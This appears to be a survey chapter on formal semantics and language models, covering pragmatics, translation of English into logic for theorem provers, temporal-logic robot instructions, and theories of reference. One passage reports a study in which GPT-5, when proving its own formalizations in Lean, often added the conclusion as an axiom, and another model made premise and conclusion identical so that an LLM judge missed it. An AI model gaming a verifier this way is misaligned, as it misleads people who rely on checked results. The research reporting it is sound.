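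The closest counterpart to truth conditions for an order is the set of worlds in which the addressee complies. The order "Seal every heavy box" requires no further action in w3, because box b is already sealed and box c is light. The linguist Paul Portner proposed that an order adds an item to the addressee's to-do list, so it affects the context differently from a statement.

We can't simply use entailment to derive one order from another. In every world where the robot seals box c, it seals box c or burns it. But a dispatcher who orders the robot to seal box c has not ordered it to seal box c or burn it, which would seem to let the robot choose. The philosopher Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941. A robot that reasons from its instructions therefore needs rules for what an order permits as well as a definition of compliance.

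### What "some" conveys

A dispatcher who reads "Some of the boxes are sealed" will probably conclude that not all of them are. The sentence doesn't entail this, because it is also true when all of them are sealed. In their rational speech act framework, the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank explain the inference as reasoning about the speaker's choice of words.

Suppose there are two boxes, and a speaker who knows how many are sealed can say "none", "some" or "all". "None" is true if neither box is sealed, "some" if one or both are, and "all" if both are.

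1. A literal listener who hears "some" rules out zero and has no reason to prefer one to two, so each gets probability 1/2. "All" would give two probability 1.
2. A speaker chooses among the words in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the true number. If one box is sealed, only "some" is true, so the speaker says it with probability 1. If both are, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
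3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares these two probabilities. One sealed box gets 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4, and two get 1/4.

Chatzikyriakidis and Talman proved that these values are exact, given a uniform prior, equal weights for the three words, and α = 1. A uniform prior means the listener at first considers the three numbers equally likely. The speaker raises each score to the power α, so a higher α makes the speaker prefer informative words more strongly. With α = 2, the speaker with two sealed boxes says "some" with probability only 1/5, and the listener's probabilities become 5/6 and 1/6.

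The listener's prior can outweigh this reasoning. If the listener starts with probability 3/5 for two sealed boxes and 1/5 for each of the other numbers, the same steps give 7/16 for one and 9/16 for two. After hearing "some", the listener still gives one sealed box a higher probability than the 1/4 a literal listener would, but two remains the better guess.

The result depends even more on the list of alternatives. Suppose the speaker can also say "exactly one", with the same weight and the original prior. If one box is sealed, "some" now competes with "exactly one", just as it competes with "all" when both are sealed. The speaker says "some" with probability 1/3 in either case, so the listener is back to assigning each case a probability of 1/2. To keep the inference, a theorist has to argue that speakers don't consider "exactly one" or that its extra length makes them less likely to say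 it.

A machine's program may not choose words in the way the listener assumes. A robot might display "some boxes are sealed" as soon as it finds one sealed box, without checking the rest. The report is true, but a dispatcher who reads it as a person's report would infer that the robot had found some boxes unsealed.

### Whether a machine asserts anything

Some philosophers deny that chatbots say anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions are needed to fix what words mean on a particular occasion, since the same words can express different concepts and refer to different things. On this view, a system without such intentions produces meaningless strings. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the output has no literal meaning but thinks it has meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT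 refer with Names?*, illustrates this kind of view with the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation that the politician Daniel Webster interpreted as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity.

The argument from intentions is stronger for some words than for others. "That" may well depend on what the speaker means to pick out. But Kaplan and the philosopher John Perry held that "tomorrow" refers to the day after the day of the context, whatever the speaker intends. Even for "that", Howard Wettstein proposed that the referent depends on the cues an attentive listener would reasonably rely on. If he is right, a machine without intentions could still refer to a box by displaying "that one" and lighting a lamp above it.

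One argument that machines can assert things is that an assertion is a public commitment. On this view, a chatbot's answer functions as an assertion whatever is happening inside the machine, because readers act on it, ask for its reasons and expect a correction if it is wrong. A critic will reply that the firm that runs the chatbot bears the consequences of a false answer, which suggests that the commitment belongs to the firm.

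They can also say that an assertion expresses a belief and that the machine has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models under certain conditions, if we understand these states undemandingly. On Keeling and Street's realism about characters, the beliefs would belong to the character. But their case relies on the theory that having a mind just means being something whose behaviour can be predicted by treating it as having one, which most philosophers reject, according to Chalmers. His quasi-beliefs might support quasi-assertions.

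These positions have different consequences for a chatbot that displays "Box c is sealed" when box c is open. If the output is meaningless, it is strictly neither true nor false, though a reader who takes it as English will form a false belief. On Mallory's view, the output's meaning is part of the make-believe, and we can criticize the chatbot as an unreliable instrument, like a thermometer that reads too high. If the output is an English sentence that nobody asserts, it can still be false, because Kaplan's definition of truth in a context does not require an utterance. The chatbot is not dishonest on any of these views, although a firm that knew about the error could be.

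If the chatbot does assert the sentence, it may be lying or just mistaken. A speaker who is lying must believe that box c is open, so we again have to identify the speaker. If the chatbot's working notes in the same conversation record that box c is open, the thread that asserts the sentence also quasi-believes that the sentence is false, and we have some reason to call the thread dishonest. If the notes come from another user's conversation, one thread is right and the other is mistaken, and we could call the chatbot dishonest only if a single speaker spanned both conversations.

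## Translating ordinary text into logic by program

In the examples so far, a person chose the rules for each sentence and applied them by hand. A warehouse that receives thousands of reports a day would need a program to do this. Researchers have written such programs since the 1970s. Since 2023, many researchers have used a language model to write the formulas and a theorem prover to derive conclusions from them.

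### The procedure

Suppose a dispatcher receives the reports "Every heavy box is sealed" and "Box c is heavy", and asks whether box c is sealed. A typical system answers in four steps.

1. It translates the reports into ∀x[(heavy(x) ∧ box(x)) → sealed(x)] and heavy(c), and the question into sealed(c).
2. It adds background facts that the text leaves out. Here it needs box(c), because neither report's formula implies that c is a box.
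3. It asks a theorem prover to derive sealed(c) from these premises. If that fails, it asks for ¬sealed(c).
4. It answers "true" if the prover derived sealed(c), "false" if the prover derived ¬sealed(c), and "uncertain" if the prover derived neither.

Here the prover derives sealed(c), so the answer is "true". The system has made no mistake, even though box c is not sealed in w1. It only works out what the reports entail, and the first report is false in w1. If it had a complete list of the boxes and their properties, it could instead use a model checker, a program that applies Tarski's clauses to a single model.

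### From hand-written grammars to language models

The first programs followed Montague closely. In 1978, for example, Joyce Friedman and David Warren published a method for parsing his grammars. Such parsers gave exact translations, but only for the words and constructions in a small fragment of English. Combinatory categorial grammar, which adds general rules to the simple categorial grammars described earlier, allowed wider coverage. In the 2000s, parsers that had learned from tens of thousands of annotated newspaper sentences could analyse most written English. Johan Bos's program Boxer turned their output into Kamp's discourse structures and then into first-order logic.

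A common test for such systems was FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems that a European project published in 1996. The problems are grouped by topic, such as quantifiers, plurals and comparatives, so a researcher can see which part of a theory fails. Some problems, such as those with "most", need more than first-order logic. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman describe two lines of work that used the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) for such inferences. Koji Mineshima and colleagues started from categorial derivations in 2015, and Jean-Philippe Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis used a different grammar system for FraCaS in 2017.

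In all these systems, a researcher can trace each part of a formula to a word or a rule. A language model can write a formula for almost any sentence, but no explicit rule connects the formula to the words, so we again have to take the translation on trust.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate each problem into logic ten times, ran a prover on each translation, and took a majority vote. With GPT-4, this method was 98.3% accurate on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated rule puzzles. On FOLIO, whose stories were written by experts, its accuracy was 72.5%, not significantly different from the 75.3% GPT-4 achieved by reasoning step by step in English. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) chose among four kinds of solver to suit the problem, and sent the solver's error messages back to the language model to correct its formulas. Across five benchmarks,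 this improved on step-by-step reasoning by 18.4% on average.

### Separating translation errors from proof errors

A wrong answer may come from a bad translation or from a failure to find the proof, and overall accuracy does not distinguish between them. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, tested translation on its own. They gave four language models each sentence with a vocabulary defining every symbol, and a solver checked whether each model's formula was equivalent to a reference formula. The best model, o3-mini, correctly translated 94% of 159 sentences from a logic course and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO.

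Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the benchmark. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 FOLIO items by hand and found wrong reference formulas in 42.5% of them. They also found errors in 42% of 100 items from MALLS, a collection that GPT-4 generated. When they corrected the references and vocabularies, the language model Gemma 4 31B's score on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. On the sentences they judged unambiguous, its score was 82.7%.

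Some of the errors in MALLS go back to its instructions for human checkers. These accept the following formula for "A turtle has a shell and can swim":

∃x(turtle(x) → (shell(x) ∧ canswim(x))).

A single cardboard box makes this true, because a box is not a turtle.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) compared three methods across five language models. The first was step-by-step reasoning in English. The second translated the whole problem into logic and ran a prover. In the third, their own "hybrid" method, the language model wrote a proof as a series of short steps and gave a verdict. A program then translated each step separately, and a prover checked each one. If the verdict was "uncertain", the prover tried to derive the conclusion or its negation from the premises and the steps that had passed. Any other verdict stood.

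| Benchmark | Problems | Reasoning in English | Whole translation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 182 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 210 | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 225 | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 200 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Whole translation does best on ProofWriter, where the sentences are easy to translate but the language models often make reasoning mistakes. It does worst on FOLIO, where the English is more varied and one faulty formula can prevent a correct answer.

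The hybrid method also shows that the language models mostly reasoned correctly but stopped too early, which a prover can fix. The prover confirmed 93% of their steps. When the right answer was "true" or "false", they gave the opposite answer at most 3.1% of the time on any benchmark, but they answered "uncertain" in 19% to 47% of cases. Several of the five models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may benefit less.

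### A mistranslation of "Every robot scanned a box"

Take again the log entry "Every robot scanned a box", where r1 scanned only box a and r2 only box b. If the writer meant that each robot scanned some box or other, F1 is correct and the other two formulas are mistranslations:

- F1: ∀x[robot(x) → ∃y[box(y) ∧ scanned(x, y)]]
- F2: ∃y[box(y) ∧ ∀x[robot(x) → scanned(x, y)]]
- F3: ∀x∃y[(robot(x) ∧ box(y)) → scanned(x, y)]

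F2 has the wrong scope, so it requires both robots to have scanned the same box. F3 uses → where it needs ∧, which makes it almost uninformative. Anything in the warehouse that is not a box can serve as y and make the formula true.

Add the background facts robot(r1) and robot(r2), and ask the prover two questions.

| Formula | Did r1 scan a box? | Did r1 and r2 scan the same box? |
|---|---|---|
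| F1 | true | uncertain |
| F2 | true | true |
| F3 | uncertain | uncertain |

The second question has a short proof from F2. F2 requires a box, d, that every robot scanned. Since r1 and r2 are robots, both scanned d. Each step is valid, but the conclusion is false in the warehouse.

A benchmark would count F2 as correct if it asked only the first question, and F3 if it asked only the second. Most evaluations rely on questions like these. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known weakness of the method. Comparing the formula with a reference avoids the problem, but then someone has to decide which reading is right. F2 is a possible reading of the English sentence, and a reference that allows only one reading will penalize a language model for choosing the other.

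### How other failures show up

A system that translates text into logic for a prover can answer "uncertain" when a reader would answer "true", because the translation omits a fact, uses two names for one predicate, or puts too much into one predicate. Olausson and colleagues give an example with two premises, that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not derive that Harry gains knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of "like" and "likes", which a solver treats as unrelated predicates. In another case, a language model translated a premise about Heinrich Schmidt using the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover could not derive that he was German.

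If a system treats every statement it can't prove as false, it will deny that Harry learned anything when it can't prove that he did. This convention, called the closed-world assumption, is reasonable for a complete list. If an inventory lists every box in the building and box d is not on it, box d is not in the building. The assumption is risky for a log of inspections, since a box may be missing only because nobody has inspected it yet. Even the answer "uncertain" may be unjustified if the prover ran out of time, because a proof might still exist.

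**Undecidability.** In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every first-order formula whether it is valid. If a conclusion follows from its premises, a complete prover will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't follow, the prover may search forever, so more time does not always help. A system can therefore run a second program that searches for a finite countermodel, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

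Sometimes both searches go on forever. Suppose that the variables range only over boxes, and take these premises:

1. Every box is lighter than some box.
2. If x is lighter than y and y is lighter than z, then x is lighter than z.

Suppose that every box is lighter than some box, and that a box is lighter than anything that a heavier box is lighter than. In a finite warehouse, it follows that some box is lighter than itself. We can start with any box and keep moving to one that it is lighter than, until we reach a box we have already visited. By the second premise, that box is lighter than itself. But in an infinite row of boxes, each lighter than the next, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. So the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, and there is neither a proof nor a finite countermodel for a program to find. Adding a premise that the warehouse is finite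 would help, but first-order logic can only express this by setting a maximum number of boxes.

In practice, short texts rarely cause this problem. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, whose work on checking translations is discussed below, report that their solver settled each comparison of two formulas in under a second.

A translation error can make the premises contradict each other. Suppose one premise is the rule "If a box is either heavy or sealed but not both, it needs inspection." Box b is heavy and sealed, and the log correctly records that it does not need inspection. If the translation drops "but not both", the rule implies that box b does need inspection, which contradicts the log. Any conclusion then follows from the premises. Of the 52 cases in which Canoğlu and Qara's repair step gave a wrong answer, 41 came from contradictory formulas. Their system tries to prove the conclusion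 before its negation, so a contradiction makes it answer "true". A system can detect the problem by trying to prove both the conclusion and its negation, or by checking the premises for consistency first.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean and prove the answers. Lean checks that a proof follows from its axioms, but it cannot check that the axioms match the English, so a valid proof can be of the wrong formula. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together and was free to choose its answer, 94% to 98% of its "true" and "false" answers were right. The researchers found no systematic cheating under these conditions, even when they hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

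The researchers then made the language model write the formulas first and prove the result in a second stage, without changing the formulas. GPT-5 added axioms at the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts. In most of these it added the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 did so only once, but one of its translations contained an error that was harder to detect. The premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further rule connecting medals won in a city to the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. The proof was valid, the answer matched the benchmark, and the language model acting as judge did not detect the error.

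### Instructions in temporal logic

A robot that receives orders needs formulas about what happens over time. Engineers often use linear temporal logic, whose models are Kripke structures. The worlds are states of the warehouse, and one state is accessible from another if the warehouse can get there in one step. A run is an infinite path through the states, and a formula is true or false at each point of a run:

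- □A is true if A is true now and at every later point.
- ◇A is true if A is true now or at some later point.
- A U B ("A until B") is true if B is true now or at some later point, and A is true at every point before that.

The order of the operators matters, as it does for quantifiers. "Keep going back to the charger" should become □◇charging, which means that at every point a visit is still to come. Reversing the operators gives ◇□charging, which a robot can obey by driving to its charger and staying there forever.

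"Until" causes a less obvious error. The direct translation of "Do not move box c until it is sealed" is ¬moved(c) U sealed(c), which requires box c to be sealed eventually. If nobody ever seals the box and the robot never touches it, the formula is false, even though most people would say the robot obeyed the order. A better translation is (¬moved(c) U sealed(c)) ∨ □¬moved(c).

Once the formula is right, a program can build a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy it. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested both the translation and the building of the controller. They generated 1,475 formulas, turned them into English with fixed templates, and had three language models paraphrase the English sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at translating the sentences back into formulas, with 67.7% correct when its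 prompt contained no examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, for example when they had more nested temporal operators, but sentence length mattered much less.

A second test used instructions about coloured regions on a robot's map, and the score dropped to 48.4%. The software built a controller for 97.3% of the correct translations it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula. Because translation was clearly the weak part, the system turns each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before the robot moves.

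Linking phrases to the right propositions is particularly difficult. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), each requirement came with a description of its domain. GPT-4o translated 8.3% of the requirements correctly without examples, and the paper's own specialized system translated 27.8%. The language models' main mistake was writing grammatical formulas with proposition names that did not match the description. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had found the same weakness in earlier systems that were supposed to be reliable.

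### Checking a translation by translating it back

Users can confirm one instruction, but they are unlikely to check hundreds of rules carefully. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automated the check for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the language model tries to find and repair the faulty step.

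In a separate comparison of the original and the back-translated English, the rules that failed the solver's check had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as those that passed. But a rule can pass and still be wrong. Suppose the language model wrongly translates the robots' log entry as F2. The back-translation is "There is a box that every robot scanned", which is then translated into F2 again. The two formulas agree, so the rule passes. A person who compared the back-translation with the log would be much more likely to notice the error.

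### The Formal Atlas

In the Formal Atlas, which Chatzikyriakidis and Talman described in November 2026, people and language models translated theories of meaning into the language of Rocq. The largest part encodes the seventeen syntactic rules of Montague's 1973 grammar and the seventeen rules that translate English into his intensional logic. It interprets English both through the logic and directly from the grammatical analysis, and includes a proof that the two interpretations always agree. The same work includes the countermodel for the rising temperature.

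A second part covers Daniel Gallin's logic, in which ordinary variables replace Montague's operators ^ and ˇ. It includes a proof that the translation from one logic to the other preserves interpretations, and a program that converts proofs in the tenseless part of Montague's logic into proofs in Gallin's. Rocq has checked 443 statements about Montague's grammar and 225 about Gallin's logic.

The first version of the Montague encoding had two errors. The type for verb phrases such as "walks" had an extra layer of intension in its result, so sentences needed a ˇ that Montague's do not have. The clause for "necessarily" was also wrong. For Montague, a sentence is necessary if it is true at every world and every time, but the encoding covered only other worlds at the present time. Suppose that in every world the thermometer shows ninety at noon, but in some worlds it shows something else at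 one o'clock. At noon, "Necessarily, the thermometer shows ninety" would be true under the encoding and false under Montague's definition.

Rocq accepted the proofs despite both errors because it checks that a theorem follows from the definitions in the file, and theorems can follow from wrong definitions. Proving that the two interpretations agree could not have guaranteed that either one was Montague's. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman found the mistakes by comparing the encoding with Montague's paper.

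Rocq also verified that Montague's rules, taken literally, cannot generate two of the example sentences printed in his paper. The Atlas records a correction separately. A proof assistant can't check the translation, but it is still worth using because it makes people write down every rule, which reveals some consequences that readers had missed or quietly repaired.

The Atlas is far from covering the field. It lists 230 sources, but only 43 entries link to Rocq files, and Chatzikyriakidis and Talman say that independent people still need to compare the files with the sources. This comparison is more important because they used GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Claude Fable to write definitions and proofs, and language models can produce proofs much faster than people can reread the literature. A related project, Linglib, is building a shared library of linguistic analyses in Lean.

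### What a formula still leaves out

Lewis objected that someone can translate a sentence into Markerese without knowing when the sentence is true. The same objection applies to a program that outputs ∀x[(heavy(x) ∧ box(x)) → sealed(x)]. The predicate names remind us what the designer had in mind, but the prover would find the same proofs if we replaced them with P1, P2 and P3 in every formula.

In their survey, Brunello and colleagues define the task as producing a formula along with a list of its symbols, a label giving the intended meaning of each symbol, and any background axioms. With these, a reader can judge whether a translation is faithful. But the label for "sealed" is a phrase such as "x is sealed", which helps only someone who already understands English.

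Lewis allowed that a translation can stand in for semantics if someone provides a real semantics for the target language. For first-order logic, Tarski's clauses give part of that semantics, but someone still has to specify the intended model. Neither running a prover nor translating the formula back into English specifies it.

### Do machines need typed representations?

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *The Algebra of Meaning*, argue that language models go wrong because they lack Montague's types and rules of composition, and that more data will not fix this. They work for Savassan, whose system the paper promotes. The paper describes a plan for evaluating the system but gives no results.

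Their main example is the sentence "The CEO is a fraud" posted on an online platform. They point out that it is at once a moral judgment, a legal claim that requires evidence, and an act that may make the writer liable. A filter that only recognizes hostile language would miss these differences. Their system would first turn a post into a logical form and then apply each country's laws to it. A complaint about a faulty product would become defect_claim(product_x, company_y), which might count as criminal defamation in Korea and as protected opinion in the United States.

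The argument for translating text into logic is strongest when a decision needs an explanation. If a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it can see from the logical form which claim the system found and which rule it applied, and a program can check the step from one to the other. Types also catch some mistakes, such as using one symbol with different numbers of arguments. That was the most common syntax error across the language models in the LINC experiments, where 13% of GPT-4's formulas contained syntax errors.

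But Jeong and colleagues also describe hallucination, in which a language model invents facts, as a type error. This seems wrong in most cases. "Box c is sealed" has the same type whether it is true or false. F1 and F2 both have type t, so a type checker would accept either translation of the log. One of the errors in the Formal Atlas was in a type, and Rocq accepted that too.

Translating a text once and then discarding it is also risky. The form defect_claim(product_x, company_y) does not record whether the user stated the defect as a fact or an opinion, although the American rule depends on that distinction. In a similar example from the survey by Brunello and colleagues, "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula that relates students to exams, one that uses the single predicate "passed some exam", or one that also mentions grades. Only the last can help with later questions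 about grades. No vocabulary is best for every purpose, and often nobody knows in advance what the later questions will be.

An end-to-end language model, which answers directly from the text, avoids this problem because it keeps the original wording. It can also use the fact that Harry is a person without anyone adding an axiom. Many sentences with tense, "probably" or "believes" have no agreed translation into first-order logic, but a language model can still answer questions about them. It was slightly more accurate than whole translation on FOLIO. However, its answer may not follow from the text, even when its explanation is fluent, and translation was more accurate on the longer proofs in ProverQA.

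The best results on those two benchmarks came from combining the methods: the language model read the text and proposed the steps, and a prover checked them and took over where the model's confidence was low. This gives less assurance than a complete formal proof, because the system keeps a high-confidence verdict even if some of its steps fail the check. Translating every instruction in full and asking someone to confirm the translation is probably worthwhile for a robot whose designer has already fixed the predicates and whose mistakes have serious consequences. For a stranger's complaint about a product, it makes more sense to keep the text and translate only the claims that someone needs to prove.

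## Establishing what the machine's words refer to

Montague's grammar treats "box" as a constant, and a model assigns it a set of things, but none of the frameworks of Tarski, Kripke and Montague explains why that set should contain boxes and not forklifts. A designer chose the set for the hand-built robot, but nobody chose one for a language model. Even a designer's choice needs something to connect it to physical boxes.

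### Why a list does not explain reference

Field (1972) argued in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that Tarski had explained less than most philosophers thought. Tarski's clauses reduce the truth of a long sentence to what its names denote and what its predicates apply to. But Tarski only listed what each name denotes and what each predicate applies to: "a" denotes box a, "heavy" applies to the heavy things, and so on.

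Field compared listing what each word refers to with listing the valence of each chemical element, a number that describes how its atoms combine with others. The list would give +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on. Every entry would be correct, but no chemist would accept the list as an explanation of valence, because valence depends on the structure of atoms, which the list does not mention. Field thought reference also needs an explanation in terms of facts that are not themselves about meaning.

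Suppose a fourth box arrives and the name "d" starts to appear in the robot's log. The list has no entry for "d", and we can't work out what to add from the entries for "a", "b" and "c". If we knew why "a" denotes box a, we would know what to look for. A list was good enough for Tarski, who wanted a definition of truth that mathematicians could safely use, but someone who has to find out what a machine's words refer to also needs to know why a name denotes a particular object.

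### Six interpretations with the same truths

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that we cannot work out what the words refer to from the truth values of sentences, however many we have. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the simplest version of his argument, in which a permutation of the world's objects makes "cat" apply to something else, perhaps cherries. If we reinterpret all the other words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.

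To try this in the warehouse, leave the robots aside, so that a, b and c are the only objects. Suppose the boxes stand in a circle, in every world, with b clockwise from a, c clockwise from b, and a clockwise from c. Let π be the function that takes each box to the next one clockwise. We now reinterpret the language:

- Each name denotes the box clockwise from its old bearer, so "a" denotes box b.
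- Each predicate applies to a box if it used to apply to the box before it, so "heavy" applies to any box that comes right after a heavy one.

| World | "heavy", original | "heavy", new | "sealed", original | "sealed", new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | b, c | a, c | a, b | b, c |
| w2 | b, c | a, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| w3 | b | c | a, b | b, c |
| w4 | b | c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

"Box a is sealed" was true in w1 because box a is one of the sealed boxes. It is still true, because "a" now denotes box b, and "sealed" now applies to boxes b and c. "Every heavy box is sealed" was false in w1 because box c is heavy but not sealed. It is still false, but the counterexample is now box a.

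Tarski's clauses show that this holds for every sentence. For any assignment g, let πg be the assignment that gives each variable the box clockwise from the one g gives it. Then g satisfies a formula under the original interpretation if and only if πg satisfies it under the new one:

1. For atomic formulas, this follows from how we reinterpreted the predicates, since π never takes two boxes to the same box.
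2. For ¬, ∧ and →, only the parts matter, and the two interpretations agree on the parts.
3. For ∀ and ∃, as x runs through all the boxes, so does π(x). If every box passes the test under one interpretation, every box passes it under the other.
4. For □ and ◇, the accessible worlds are the same as before, and the interpretations agree at each of them.

Three boxes have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, including the one that moves nothing, so there are six interpretations. All six give every sentence the same truth value in every world, so they assign the same propositions and entailments, even for sentences nobody has used yet. An account based on any of the six would pass the first three of our five tests, but only one of them ties the words to the right things.

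The permutation π does not change the meaning of "every", because A is a subset of B exactly when π(A) is a subset of π(B). In a 1966 lecture, Tarski proposed defining the logical notions as those that no permutation of the objects affects. The argument casts doubt on the reference of names and of words like "heavy", "sealed" and "box".

### What this means for a system trained on text

A language model learns from strings. If the people who wrote its training text had used their words in one of the other five ways, they could still have written the same true sentences in the same order, and training would have produced the same network. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a community speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same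 statistics as ours, a language model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights. So we cannot find out what "sealed" refers to by examining only the strings and the weights.

The language model's words may still refer to something. Truth values don't fix reference for people either, yet people refer to boxes. Putnam himself did not accept that reference is radically indeterminate. He was arguing against metaphysical realists, who hold that the world is entirely independent of how we think about it. He thought they could not explain why the strange interpretations are wrong.

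Text can still contain information about the world. A reader who knew only the logical words could learn from "Some heavy box is not sealed" that something has one property and lacks another.

Obedience doesn't settle what the robot's words refer to either. If a dispatcher orders the robot to fetch box a, we can reinterpret "fetch" along with everything else, so that the robot "fetches" a box when it brings the preceding box. The robot then complies with the order in exactly the same cases. But the interpretations differ on whether the box that "a" refers to is the one in front of the camera when the robot displays "a".

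### What could single out one interpretation

Putnam foresaw that people would appeal to such causal facts, and replied that "Reference is a causal relation" is just one more sentence, which the strange interpretations can make true by reinterpreting "causal". Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a causal theorist requires words to actually be causally related to the things they refer to, not merely that a sentence about causes come out true. An interpretation that violates this requirement is wrong, whatever sentences it makes true. This answer seems right to me, but we still have to say which relation matters.

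Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble each other. Being heavy, for example, is more natural than coming clockwise after a heavy box. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines fitting people's usage with assigning natural properties to their words. The best argument for this view is that no amount of usage can rule out every strange interpretation by itself. Bas van Fraassen objects that we don't need this metaphysics to understand ourselves, since speakers cannot sensibly wonder whether their own word "cat" refers to cats. He may be right, but his point does not help with a robot, whose words we interpret from outside.

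A more serious problem is that two interpretations can be equally natural. Suppose the fourth box, d, is light and sealed in every world, just like box a. If we swap a and d, the sets for "heavy" and "sealed" stay the same, so both predicates are as natural as before, but "a" now denotes box d. To find out which box "a" names, we would ask who put the label on it.

Kripke's causal chains provide that kind of answer. Someone names an object, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. The view's strength is that it explains how people can refer to things they know little about or have false beliefs about. Its main difficulty is that causation alone doesn't tell us which of a name's many causes it refers to. When the robot displays "c", the causes include the box, its label, the light that reaches the camera and the camera itself. Kripke also required that the person who receives a name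 intend to use it with the same reference. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark does not meet this requirement.

Davidson's radical interpreter has no dictionary or history of the language. The interpreter observes which sentences speakers hold true in which circumstances, and looks for a theory of truth that makes the speakers mostly right. If the robot displays "sealed(c)" whenever someone has taped box c shut, that is evidence for one such theory. The argument for this approach is that children have no better evidence when they learn to speak, so there can't be more to meaning than such evidence could reveal. But the evidence concerns whole sentences, so all six interpretations fit it equally well. Davidson accepted this and concluded that reference is only a device for calculating truth conditions, and that there is no further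 fact about what a word refers to. His view is consistent, but it implies that our fourth test requires something that does not exist.

Others look to perception and action. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. If every symbol is defined only by more symbols, a learner is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols directly to the senses. In the warehouse, this distinguishes the interpretations, because taping box c shut changes the robot's entry for "c", and taping box a shut does not.

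The difficulty is leaving room for mistakes. Suppose the robot displays "sealed" in response to shiny labels as well as sealed boxes. If the word referred to whatever makes the robot display it, the robot could never be wrong. Defenders usually answer that the detector's function is to detect seals, because a designer or a training process kept it for that purpose. Distant things are another problem. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that people refer to Napoleon, electrons and black holes without having perceived them.

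According to conceptual role theories, a word's meaning is the part it plays in a person's reasoning. This works well for "and", and for a phrase like "perpetual motion machine", which is meaningful although it refers to nothing. But the permutations don't change any relations between words, so conceptual role cannot determine which of the six interpretations is correct unless it includes relations to things outside the language.

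### Whether form is enough for meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in 2020. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks, pixels or mouth movements. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation.

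The best-known illustration in Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) is an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus then had to determine which object is a coconut, knowing that "coconut" often occurs near certain other words wouldn't help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either.

William Merrill and colleagues later studied a formal version of the question, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarize in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* If expressions in a language keep the same value in every context, a learner can use the assertions in a text to emulate their meanings. If their values can change with context, as in English, this may be impossible for any program. Even successful emulation concerns how expressions relate to one another and does not connect them to objects such as a coconut.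 A theorem that entailment can be inferred from the probabilities of texts also concerns relations between expressions, not their connection to objects.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference is the key to meaning. Their main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so our concept of a stamp cannot come from them. It depends on people paying for a stamp and using it to have a letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could use one to buy stamps.

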